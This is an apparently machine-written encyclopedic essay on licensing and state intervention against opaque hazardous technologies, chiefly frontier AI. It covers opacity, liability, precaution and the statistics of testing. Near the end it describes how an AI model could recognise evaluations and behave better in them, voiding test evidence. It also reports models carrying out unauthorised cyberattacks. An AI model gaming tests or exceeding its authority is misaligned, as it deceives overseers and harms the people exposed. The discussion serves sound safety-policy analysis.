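# Licensing and State Intervention Against Developers of Opaque, Hazardous Technologies

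## The principle and the argument for it

In most industrial countries, a firm may not sell a new medicine, start up a nuclear reactor or carry passengers in a new type of airliner until a regulator accepts the firm's evidence that doing so is safe enough. These rules rest on the general principle that the state may inspect, license or stop an activity when the developer of a hazardous technology does not disclose how it works or cannot show that it is safe.

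Most of the practical experience with this principle comes from drugs, chemicals and reactors. Since 2023 several writers have applied versions of varying strictness to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Russell (2023), a Berkeley computer scientist, gave the US Senate a short version in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*. He argued that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, and cited nuclear power, aviation and medicines as precedents. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, apply the duty to development as well as release, and let regulators decide how much risk is acceptable. *Taking control* (2023) is stricter still, proposing to prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer offers affirmative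 evidence of safety.

These proposals all place a duty on the developer. The general principle is more modest because it permits the state to intervene without requiring it to.

### Five premises

The argument for the principle runs as follows.

1. Developers of hazardous technology expose other people to grave harm that those people did not accept.
2. Whoever does so owes them a showing that the risk is acceptable.
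3. A developer that refuses to disclose how the technology works, or is unable to explain it, has not made that showing.
4. The state may then act before any harm occurs.
5. What the state does must be proportionate.

Suppose a company wants to store a toxic gas in tanks beside a town. The townspeople would breathe the gas if a tank leaked, and nobody asked them whether they minded. So the company owes them good grounds for believing that leaks will be rare and small enough to live with. It has not given them those grounds if it keeps its tank test results secret or does not know why its valves sometimes stick. The state may then act before a leak happens, by sending an inspector, requiring a permit or ordering that the tanks stay empty. But it may not shut down the company's whole business if a better valve would fix the problem.

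Premises 1 to 3 concern what the developer owes the people it exposes. They do not mention the state, and someone could accept all three and still think the right remedy is a lawsuit after the leak. Premise 4 is meant to close that gap. Proposals for AI regulation rely on it heavily because it has to cover cases in which nobody yet knows whether the danger is real. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. The definition uses "could" because many of the proposed safeguards apply before anyone knows whether a model has such capabilities.

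Premise 3 can be true even if the technology is safe, because the developer may still fail to show that it is. That failure matters because of premise 2. Without premise 2, the state would have to prove danger first, and a developer could avoid intervention by keeping quiet. Premise 5 limits what the state may do, because otherwise any unanswered doubt, however slight, would justify any measure, including a ban. Anderljung and colleagues name two opposite errors: regulation so heavy that it stifles innovation, and regulation too slow for the pace of AI.

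### Hazard, risk, licence and proof

A hazard is a capacity to cause harm, and a risk is that harm weighed by its probability. Bleach is a hazard in any kitchen, but the risk is high if a toddler can reach the bottle and low if the bottle is locked away. The simplest way to calculate risk is to multiply the harm by its probability. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an accident that kills 1,000 people comes to 0.1 expected deaths a year, and so does a yearly chance of 1 in 10 of an accident that kills one person.

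Since those two accidents are not alike, engineers often grade likelihood and consequences separately. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, does this for electronic safety systems. Wasil and colleagues report that it classes a failure with a chance above 1 in 1,000 a year as "frequent" and one with a chance below 1 in 10 million as "incredible". It grades consequences from "negligible" for minor injuries to "catastrophic" for multiple deaths.

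A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The state grants it on conditions and can withdraw it. An operator licence, such as a driving licence, permits a particular person or body to carry on a hazardous activity. A product licence permits a firm to market a particular product, as when a car maker obtains approval for a new model. Both the driver and the car need approval, and one approval cannot substitute for the other.

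The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence does not settle the question. When a landlord wants to keep a tenant's deposit because of a stained carpet, the landlord must usually prove that the tenant stained it. If the photographs are too blurred to tell, the tenant gets the money back. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. It is "more likely than not" in most civil disputes and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal trials.

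The standard of proof is separate from the level of risk that a regulator will tolerate, though the two are easy to confuse. Wasil and colleagues suggest, only as an illustration, that a regulator might require AI developers to keep certain risks from AI-enabled biological weapons below 1 in 100,000. The regulator would still have to decide how sure it must be that the true risk is below that threshold. If the standard of proof were low, a developer could meet even a strict threshold with weak evidence.

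A developer that carries the burden needs a way to meet it. Many industries use a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use and setting. For AI, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes governments responsible for deciding how severe the various impacts are and how much of each they will accept, and developers responsible for making the safety case.

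The precautionary principle is a family of principles. The weaker versions hold that scientific uncertainty about serious harm does not excuse inaction, and the stronger ones require restraint until the uncertainty is resolved. Proportionality, the subject of premise 5, requires that a state measure serve a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary for that aim, and not impose burdens that outweigh what it protects.

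### Withheld and intrinsic opacity

Premise 3 combines two different failings. In withheld opacity, the developer knows how the technology works, or what tests showed, but does not disclose it, like a used-car seller who will not let the buyer read a mechanic's report. In intrinsic opacity, nobody, including the developer, can explain why the technology behaves as it does. A dog breeder, for example, may hand over every record of an animal's parentage and training and still not know why it growls at one visitor and ignores the next.

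Jenna Burrell drew a similar distinction for algorithms. *What's Happening Inside the Black Box* (2016) calls her three categories intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity. A system has illiterate opacity when only people with technical training can understand it. This is a serious problem for someone whose loan application an algorithm has rejected, but much less of one for a state dealing with a developer, because the state can hire people with the training.

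Two makers of a new solvent could leave their neighbours equally uninformed about its dangers for different reasons. One might have fed it to rats for two years, found tumours and hidden the results. The other might have no results, because no existing test can tell what its solvent does in the body over a lifetime. An order to open the files would reveal a good deal at the first firm but nothing at the second, where an answer would require new research. The first firm also knew that its neighbours might be in danger, and it is accountable for that as well as for the danger itself. A third manufacturer might be ignorant because it chooses not to run an inexpensive test, in which case an order to run the test would provide the missing information.

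A frontier AI developer can be opaque in both ways at once. It may keep its training methods and some of its test results confidential, and it may also be unable to explain what the training produced. This inability comes from the training process, which Russell describes as quintillions of small random adjustments to the parameters of a vast circuit that improve its performance on large sets of data. Nobody writes down the resulting rules. Russell calls the finished systems black boxes because their makers can examine the internals as closely as they like and still find them largely impossible to understand.

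### The scale of intervention

States have a range of powers over developers, and the principle does not specify which one to use. The powers below are in rough order of severity.

| Power | What the state does | A real instance |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Makes the developer publish or hand over information | A US law of 1986 makes many factories report their releases of toxic chemicals, and the government publishes the figures |
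| Registration | Makes the developer put itself or its product on an official list | Firms that make or import a tonne or more of a chemical a year in the European Union must, in general, register it |
| Inspection | Sends officials to look for themselves | Officers of the US Food and Drug Administration visit the factories that make medicines |
| Licensing | Forbids the activity to anyone without permission | Nobody may run a commercial power reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
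| Suspension | Stops the activity for a time | US aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, and let it fly again in November 2020 |
| Prohibition or takeover | Ends the activity, or takes control of the firm | Britain banned the last type of asbestos still in use in 1999; Japan took majority control of the owner of the Fukushima reactors in 2012 |

The order is only approximate, since a two-day suspension may cost a firm less than a licence application that takes years. The powers are also often combined. A licence, for example, normally requires its holder to keep records and admit inspectors. Anderljung and colleagues combine several powers for frontier AI: registration and reporting, so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce safety standards, such as a supervisory authority with the power to punish or a licence.

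The kind of opacity affects what each power can achieve. Disclosure and inspection work directly on withheld opacity, because the information exists and the state can obtain it. Where the opacity is intrinsic, an inspector with access to every file will learn only what the developer knows. A licence condition can require further research or testing, and a suspension can halt the activity while somebody does it, but neither guarantees that the research will succeed.

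### The Collingridge dilemma

A state that wants to act before harm occurs faces a difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He wrote that a technology can be controlled in its early stages, but that people know too little about its harmful consequences at that point to justify controlling it. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

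*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains both halves. Knowledge comes late because early designs keep changing, and because many effects appear only once a technology is in wide use and people have adjusted their habits to it. Control gets harder because the technology acquires owners, workers and customers who want it to continue. The article gives the example of cars, which people began to clean up only after putting millions of polluting ones on the road. It also describes a related problem that Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters found in fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can bear, and political pressure pushes the authorities to allow a bigger catch when they are in doubt.

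According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, regulators have done better since 1980 than a strict reading of the dilemma implies, in which they always act too early to know the harms or too late to control them. They have done well where a technology was new but its way of doing harm was familiar, as with the pollutants from burning fuel. They have also done well with reactors and airliners, whose worst accidents are rare and hard to predict, but where engineers could build in several layers of backup and technically competent organisations ran the equipment. Regulators have had more trouble with newly identified ways of doing harm, and with technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined. General-purpose AI looks more like these harder cases, although, as with nuclear power, it helps that a small number of organisations build the most capable systems.

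People disagree about what policy follows from the dilemma. Adam Thierer, a critic of pre-emptive regulation, argues in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) that its implicit solution is to control new technologies while they are young and manageable. Collingridge's own advice was more about staying able to change course. According to Genus and Stirling, it included keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and favouring many small units over a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. On that view, a licence is useful because the state can change its terms or revoke it as evidence comes in.

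### Why frontier AI raises the question now

Frontier AI combines the dilemma with both kinds of opacity, and it leaves little time. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He runs one of those companies, Anthropic, so he is well placed to know but also has an interest in the claim. The Associated Press, in a report that WPXI carried in December 2026, noted that frontier models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. It quoted Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, as finding it harder to understand why the models do what they do. In the same report, Russell likened the companies' pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human-level intelligence, to Russian roulette. Amodei (2026) accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier,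 Part 2* that control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it, and on whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. US federal law still mostly lacks that requirement. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary. Ideas in Congress range from letting the commerce secretary request proof of reasonable care (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026) to permanently banning superintelligence (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

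## Exposing others to risk without their consent

Premise 1 comes from John Stuart Mill's harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that society may coerce someone only to prevent harm to others. He applied this to risk as well as actual harm, so liberty does not protect an act that brings "a definite risk of damage" to a person or to the public. But he thought governments could abuse a power to prevent harm more easily than a power to punish it. Because poisons have many innocent uses, he objected to requiring a doctor's certificate from every buyer and wanted shopkeepers to record each buyer's name and purpose instead.

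Almost everything people do puts somebody at risk. Anyone who makes toast might start a fire that kills a neighbour. If people had a right not to be exposed to any risk by others, ordinary life would be forbidden. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Requiring consent does not solve it, because a driver cannot ask everyone along her route, and if she had to, any one of them could stop her from driving.

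Adding up advantages and disadvantages avoids paralysis but creates another problem. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that, on a utilitarian view, a large enough advantage to one person can always justify a disadvantage to another. Utilitarianism also makes no moral distinction between taking a risk oneself and imposing the same risk on someone else. Premise 1 depends on that distinction, so it needs an account of which impositions are wrong that does not also rule out making toast.

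### When a risky act may be banned

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick examines this problem in detail. He is a useful test because he believed in strong natural rights and wanted as little government as possible. He pictures each person as surrounded by a border that others may not ordinarily cross without consent, and asks why we do not simply let people cross it if they pay for the damage.

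One of Nozick's answers is to allow a ban on acts that people would fear even if payment were guaranteed. Suppose a man hears that someone may break his arm next month and will pay him $2,000 if it happens. Even if $2,000 fully covers the injury, he will spend the month afraid. If everyone were free to break arms on these terms, people who were never attacked would be afraid too, and nobody would compensate them. Few people would be nervous if the threat were to borrow their car, so this argument would not justify banning that. No payment can make up for some injuries, so a rule of "cross and compensate" in effect forbids them.

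Merely probable harm is harder for Nozick to handle. He finds no principled threshold of expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) above which an action violates rights, since the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. He also notes that trains and mines may endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette played with enough empty chambers. Society might allow the trains because it values them more, but that requires a central body with the authority to decide, which a believer in minimal government would like to avoid.

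Nozick then sets out three possible responses to a risky act. Society can ban it, allow it if the people actually harmed receive compensation, or allow it if everyone exposed to the risk does. A ban may also require compensation. If we forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, we gain safety while they lose something nearly everyone else has, so we should make up their disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. We owe nothing to a manufacturer whom we stop from using an efficient but very dangerous process near people's homes, provided that he has other profitable ways to work. A frontier AI developer looks much more like the manufacturer. But Nozick admits that the distinction depends on how one describes the act, since the manufacturer is also just "earning a living".

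### Acting without knowing that it is safe

The passage closest to premises 2 and 3 comes in Nozick's next chapter, on the private punishment of wrongdoers, where he considers an "epistemic principle of border crossing." Under this principle, if an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition held, a person may not do it without knowing that the condition holds. For example, someone who takes a watch from a thief without knowing it was stolen does not violate the thief's rights but still acts wrongly. Nozick also gives a weaker version, under which a person who knows that the condition matters may not act until he has determined, from the best feasible position for doing so, that it holds.

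If we replace the punishment with a hazardous technology, and guilt with "the risk is acceptably low", the same reasoning seems to strongly support the general principle. A developer that does not know whether its system is safe must not expose people to it, even if the system turns out to be harmless.

Whether the argument forbids too much depends on what the condition is. If it is that nobody will get hurt, no driver or surgeon can know that it holds, so the argument would forbid driving and surgery. If it is that the risk is below some tolerable level, drivers can usually know that from accident statistics, and a developer might know it from testing without being able to explain how its system works. Intrinsic opacity would then be a reason for doubt, but not a conclusive one. Somebody still has to choose the tolerable level, and Nozick has already said that his theory cannot determine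 it. He also had an easier case, because everybody agrees that punishing an innocent person violates their rights, while people dispute whether releasing an untested AI model violates anyone's.

The epistemic principle does not cover withheld opacity, because a developer that has tested its product thoroughly and keeps the favourable results secret knows that the condition holds. An objection to the developer's silence needs a different claim of Nozick's, that a person facing a procedure of justice has a right to be shown that it is reliable and fair, and may resist if nobody shows him. Extending this claim from trials to technologies is an analogy, though a natural one, since in both cases one party decides what happens to another on grounds that the other cannot check.

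Nozick stops well short of licensing, however. He denies that individuals have a right to approve every procedure in advance, and he thinks a protective agency has only the rights its clients transfer to it, so the agency lacks that right too. It may resist procedures whose reliability nobody has shown, and it may publish a list of the ones it accepts. He remarks that it would take a brave person to use a procedure that was not on the list, so in practice the arrangement is quite close to licensing. If the agency delays a procedure to investigate it and the procedure proves reliable, the agency must pay full compensation for the delay. Applied to technology, this would allow the state to stop an opaque developer but require the state to compensate the developer if the system turned out to be safe.

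Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's larger project fails at every step. One can accept this and still keep the epistemic principle, but the state's authority to enforce it then needs a different basis.

### Risks that each person could accept

Contractualists try to draw the line between permissible and impermissible risks that Nozick could not. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if every set of principles permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. Each person's complaint counts separately, so small benefits to millions do not simply add up to outweigh one person's ruin. Rahul Kumar applied this approach to a drunk driver who hits nobody. As *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) summarises his account, the driver still wrongs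 the people he passes, because they may legitimately expect drivers to keep the risk within acceptable limits.

Contractualists disagree about whether to assess people's complaints about a risk before or after the outcome is known. Take a vaccine that protects ten million people from a painful illness but kills one of them at random. Before the injections, each person faces a 1 in 10 million chance of death and a much larger chance of benefit, so nobody has much to object to. Afterwards, one person is dead, and her complaint is far more serious than anyone's complaint about being ill. Judged by the outcome, the vaccine looks impermissible. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends this backward-looking view as worth considering, but concedes that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities and tries to avoid that result. Fried (2015) is less hopeful, arguing in *Can Contractualism Save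 Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles are cost-benefit reasoning under another name, and that the others would rule out all action if extended to everyday conduct. Endörfer proposes a compromise in which society permits highly beneficial risky activities but requires compensation for the harm they cause.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson doubts that probability and severity capture everything essential about a risk, because it also matters who imposes it and who gains. He proposes that everyone has a provisional right not to be exposed to risk, which is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly qualifies, since most people who face danger from cars also travel in them. Charles Fried had suggested something similar, a pool in which people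 trade the right to impose "normal" risks of death on one another. Nozick pointed out that this pool is unfair to children who die before they can impose any risks.

Frontier AI fits these exchanges poorly. Many people benefit from using the models, but a handful of firms impose whatever catastrophic risk there is, and hardly anyone can impose a comparable risk on them. Premise 1 is most defensible as an objection to grave, one-sided risks imposed on people who have no say in the terms.

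### Being at a developer's mercy

In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at the self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One resident, whose ten-year-old son was nearly hit by one of the cars, said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake". His wife complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to join a "beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm use the case to argue that exposing people to a risk can wrong them even if they are never harmed, because someone with unchecked power decides how safe they will be.

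This argument belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to Rome and equates freedom with not having a master. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) restates the tradition's central example, that a slave is unfree however much latitude a kind master allows. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde puts the view in terms of risk, arguing that people are unfree if they are at risk of arbitrary interference.

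The argument helps explain what is wrong with opacity even when the technology is safe. Neighbours who cannot find out what a developer is doing, or contest it, depend on its goodwill, however low the accident rate. An outside body with the power to check the developer would end that dependence. But that body must also be open to challenge, or people will depend on its goodwill instead.

Republicans and followers of Mill would disagree about how much freedom such a body takes from developers. According to Beaumont (2019), in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, Mill thought that coercion could reduce freedom of choice even without domination, and Pettit rejects this. For Mill, then, even a well-run licensing system takes some freedom from developers and must prevent enough harm to justify doing so. Niko Kolodny questions more broadly whether non-domination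 should have the role republicans give it in deciding what the state owes its citizens.

### Why not wait and sue?

Premise 4 still needs a reason why lawsuits after the harm are not enough. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better.

A firm usually knows more than a regulator about its own equipment and what each precaution would cost, which generally favours liability over regulation. A firm that expects to pay for accidents will use that knowledge, whereas a regulator may demand the wrong precaution. This is a problem for the general principle, because a developer that withholds information increases its advantage over the regulator and so strengthens the case for relying on liability. Compulsory disclosure is one solution. If the technology is intrinsically opaque, the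 developer does not know much either, which weakens the case for liability but does not make the regulator better informed.

Liability also costs less to administer than regulation. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* shows in a simple model that courts have to examine a firm's conduct only when harm occurs, while regulators have to check compliance whether or not it does.

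Regulation is easier to justify when those who cause harm could escape a lawsuit. Nozick gives the example of a polluter who costs every person in the United States twenty cents. The total is large, but no individual would sue over twenty cents. Victims of AI may also struggle to trace the harm to its source. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that developers' secrecy about testing and safety measures makes liability hard to establish.

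Finally, the firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose an activity has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, the firm is worth $5 billion, and a $100 million precaution would prevent the harm entirely. The precaution is worth buying because the expected harm is $500 million. But the firm can lose only the $5 billion it has, so its expected liability is $50 million. By declining the precaution, the firm saves $50 million on average and leaves society as a whole $400 million worse off.

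In general, a firm that cares only about expected cost will buy a precaution when

*p* × (the smaller of *H* and *W*) > *c*,

where *p* is the probability of the accident, *H* the harm, *W* the firm's wealth and *c* the cost of the precaution. In the example the firm would need to be worth more than $10 billion before the precaution paid. If victims had only an even chance of suing successfully, it would need more than $20 billion. Courts could be perfectly fair and the result would be the same, because they cannot collect money that does not exist.

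Leading AI developers are much richer than this imaginary firm. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cites a reported valuation of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic. That is about forty times the $50 billion, and a harm would have to reach about $20 trillion to create the same ten-to-one gap. But a valuation rests largely on expected profits, and a disaster caused by the firm's own product would wipe out many of them. Smaller developers would reach the limit of what they could pay sooner.

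Shavell found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) that using both regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone. Regulation falls short because regulators lack knowledge, and liability falls short because firms may escape being sued or be unable to pay.

### Liability and insurance for AI

Some recent proposals try to repair liability. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI safety standards may already carry legal weight in American courts, which can find a firm negligent even if it followed its industry's usual practice. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat's owners had breached their duty of care by not fitting a working radio receiver, although few tugs had one, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo lost. Kierans and colleagues also want AI companies to remain responsible when others misuse their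 systems, as nuclear operators are if poor security lets a third party cause harm. The European Union, by contrast, abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

Compulsory insurance addresses the firm's inability to pay. If the firm in the example had to carry $50 billion of cover, an insurer would need to charge at least $500 million without the precaution and very little with it, so the firm would spend the $100 million on the precaution. This works only if the insurer can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, which intrinsic opacity makes difficult, and only if somebody will sell that much cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it, and Kierans and colleagues note that the cap does not limit the actual harm.

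A duty to insure also restricts people before any harm occurs. Nozick wrote that a society would hardly be free if it banned every risky act by people unable to cover the damage, yet he could not see why some people should bear the costs of others' freedom.

The *Common Dreams* article calls for insurance and compensation funds scaled to plausible harms, and for personal liability for executives who certify a model as safe without due care. It treats these measures as insufficient without a licence. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which nobody could do after an existential catastrophe.

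That reply needs some care, because no payment brings back a person killed on the road either, and we still let people drive. But a driver or an insurer normally survives to pay, so the prospect of paying makes drivers more careful. A large enough catastrophe could leave no solvent defendant, and an existential one could leave no claimants or courts. Liability would then neither compensate victims nor deter developers. The case for intervening before harm occurs is therefore strongest for such catastrophes, and much weaker for something like bad financial advice from a chatbot, where the victims can sue and the developer can afford the damages.

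## Who must prove safety, and how strongly

A state that intervenes before harm occurs usually has to decide while the danger is still uncertain. Under premise 2, the developer must wait until it can show that the risk is acceptable.

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into the burden of production, which is the duty to bring evidence, and the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince whoever decides. Suppose a farmer wants to dam a stream above a village. The council can reasonably ask him for an engineer's survey, since he owns the land and can let the engineer onto it. If the survey is inconclusive, he has met his burden of production, but the council still needs a rule about whether he may build.

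The two duties can fall on different parties. A state could make AI developers test their models and hand over every result, but let them proceed unless officials showed that a model was too dangerous. Premise 2 is stricter because it puts both duties on the developer.

Someone who accepts only the duty to produce evidence has good grounds for acting against a developer that withholds its test results. The grounds are much weaker against a candid developer that does not understand its own intrinsically opaque system, because that developer may hand over all the evidence it has and still persuade nobody that the system is safe.

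The duty to produce evidence is easier to defend than the duty to persuade. The developer has the equipment, records and staff. If a lack of evidence counted in its favour, it would do best to avoid any test that might reveal a danger. The duty to persuade needs the further argument that the developer chose to create the risk, expects to profit from it, and can often redesign the technology to make it easier to check. But some people will go without useful technologies they need because nobody can yet prove they are safe, even though they are. American law has long put both duties on the maker of a new medicine, while for decades it left the government to make the case against most industrial chemicals.

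### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has many versions, and the two best known treat the burden of proof differently. Governments adopted the first, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. A government could still weigh the costs and decide not to act, and the text does not specify who must prove what.

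The second version came from a January 1998 meeting of 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They held that when an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, precautionary measures *should* be taken, even if science has not fully established the causes and effects. They also put the burden of proof on the activity's proponent instead of the public. Their statement does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible and does not mention cost.

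The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) is older and even stricter. It states that an activity should not proceed unless people fully understand its potential adverse effects. Read literally, this rule would stop every intrinsically opaque technology, however good its safety record.

In 2002, the legal scholar Richard Stewart sorted these formulations into four types. Under the mildest, regulators may act despite uncertainty. Under the second, they keep activities a safe margin below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm. The last two put the burden of proof on the developer. The third requires the developer to use the best available technology unless it shows that there is no appreciable risk, and the fourth prohibits the activity unless the developer shows this.

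The general principle permits the state to act without requiring it to, as the Rio text does, and puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread statement does. It also needs some trigger, because otherwise anyone could demand proof that an ordinary household object is harmless. In a 2006 case about a mobile phone mast, an Australian court held that the burden shifts to the developer only where there is both a threat of serious or irreversible damage and scientific uncertainty.

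### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. Suppose a government bans a nuclear reactor because it might have an accident. The power company burns coal instead, and some people die from breathing the soot. If a possibility of harm is enough to require a ban, the government must ban the coal plant too. It can't leave people without electricity either, because hospitals need it. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks, often the vivid or unfamiliar ones, and overlook the risks of the alternatives.

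His objection does not defeat the Rio version, since a government that weighs costs can compare the reactor with the coal plant. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. But the objection weakens the Wingspread version, and it would weaken premise 2 if "acceptable" meant "free of risk".

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when strong precaution applies. He took his conditions from John Rawls's account of when it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner requires that the people deciding lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. He also requires that the threats be realistic. A choice between coal and nuclear power probably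 fails the first condition, because both have long accident records, so a government should compare them in the ordinary way.

Frontier AI fits two of Gardiner's conditions fairly well. Experts disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe, and the worst outcomes they discuss include human extinction. The condition about gains is much harder to satisfy. A healthy person in a rich country may find life good enough without more advanced AI, while someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what AI could discover. Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't settle the argument between them.

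Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that precaution must be consistent. Any version of the principle has to specify how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what precaution follows. If a version recommends banning the reactor, but the same standard of harm and evidence would also rule out the ban, it has to be adjusted to require stronger evidence or a graver harm until it recommends something it does not also forbid. Steel would choose the less costly of the remaining precautions. This seems to me a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but people who disagree about how much evidence is enough can still each adopt a consistent version of the principle.

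Max More, a philosopher who advocates using technology to overcome human biological limits, would reverse the burden of proof. Under his "proactionary principle", people who propose a restriction must justify it. They must rely on science instead of popular fears, count the opportunities the restriction would destroy, and keep it proportionate to the probability and size of the harm. One of his reasons is that people did not understand the most useful inventions when they were new, so requiring understanding would have blocked them.

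A supporter of weak precaution could accept most of More's list. The disagreement is about what should happen while nobody knows whether a technology is safe, and it matters a lot whether mistakes can be undone. If a firm releases a new microbe and it spreads, nobody can recall it. The firm could fairly complain that simulating the whole biosphere first would be a heavy burden, but other species would bear the consequences of an untested release. An AI company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not after publishing the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

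### How much a clean test record proves

A developer that must show a risk is low will usually start with tests. If the system passes them all, the results put an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail, though no finite number of tests can prove that it will never fail.

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

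(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, 300 trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer needs three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million.

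In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied this sort of arithmetic to software. Engineers had set a target of around one failure in a billion hours for the most critical airliner systems. By the rule of three, confirming such a target takes three billion hours of running without failure, or more than 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still need more than 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as the developer's past record, mathematical proofs and backup versions written by separate teams, and concluded that it could not make up for so large a shortfall in testing.

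Aviation authorities still allow airliners with such software to fly. They rely heavily on how the manufacturer designed, wrote and checked the software, and accept that nobody has measured its failure rate directly. Even in this cautious industry, showing that software is safe has meant much less than demonstrating it statistically.

The rule of three also assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. Volkswagen broke this assumption by fitting diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly while it lasted, so more laboratory tests would not have revealed the cars' normal emissions. US regulators announced in 2015 that, on the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

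An AI model might do something similar without anyone planning it, if it learned in training to tell tests from real use and behave better in tests. Suppose a model passes three million trials but recognises 99% of them as tests. Only the other 30,000 show how it behaves when it detects no test, so the upper limit on its failure rate in real use rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the clean record gives no limit. OpenAI has proposed that developers track how often their models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

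### A licensing decision

Since tests can only raise or lower the estimated probability that a system is safe, a regulator has to decide what probability is enough. For example, developers might apply for licences for 1,000 AI systems. From past experience, the regulator believes that 90% of such systems are safe. 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones pass its test.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
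|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Unsafe | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Of the 875 systems that pass, 20 (2.3%) are unsafe. Whether the regulator should license a system with a 2.3% chance of being unsafe depends on how the harm to people from licensing an unsafe system compares with the benefits lost by refusing a safe one.

Let *q* be the probability that the system is unsafe, and suppose a wrongful licence costs *k* times as much as a wrongful refusal. Licensing is better when *q* × *k* is less than 1 − *q*, which means that

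*q* < 1/(*k* + 1).

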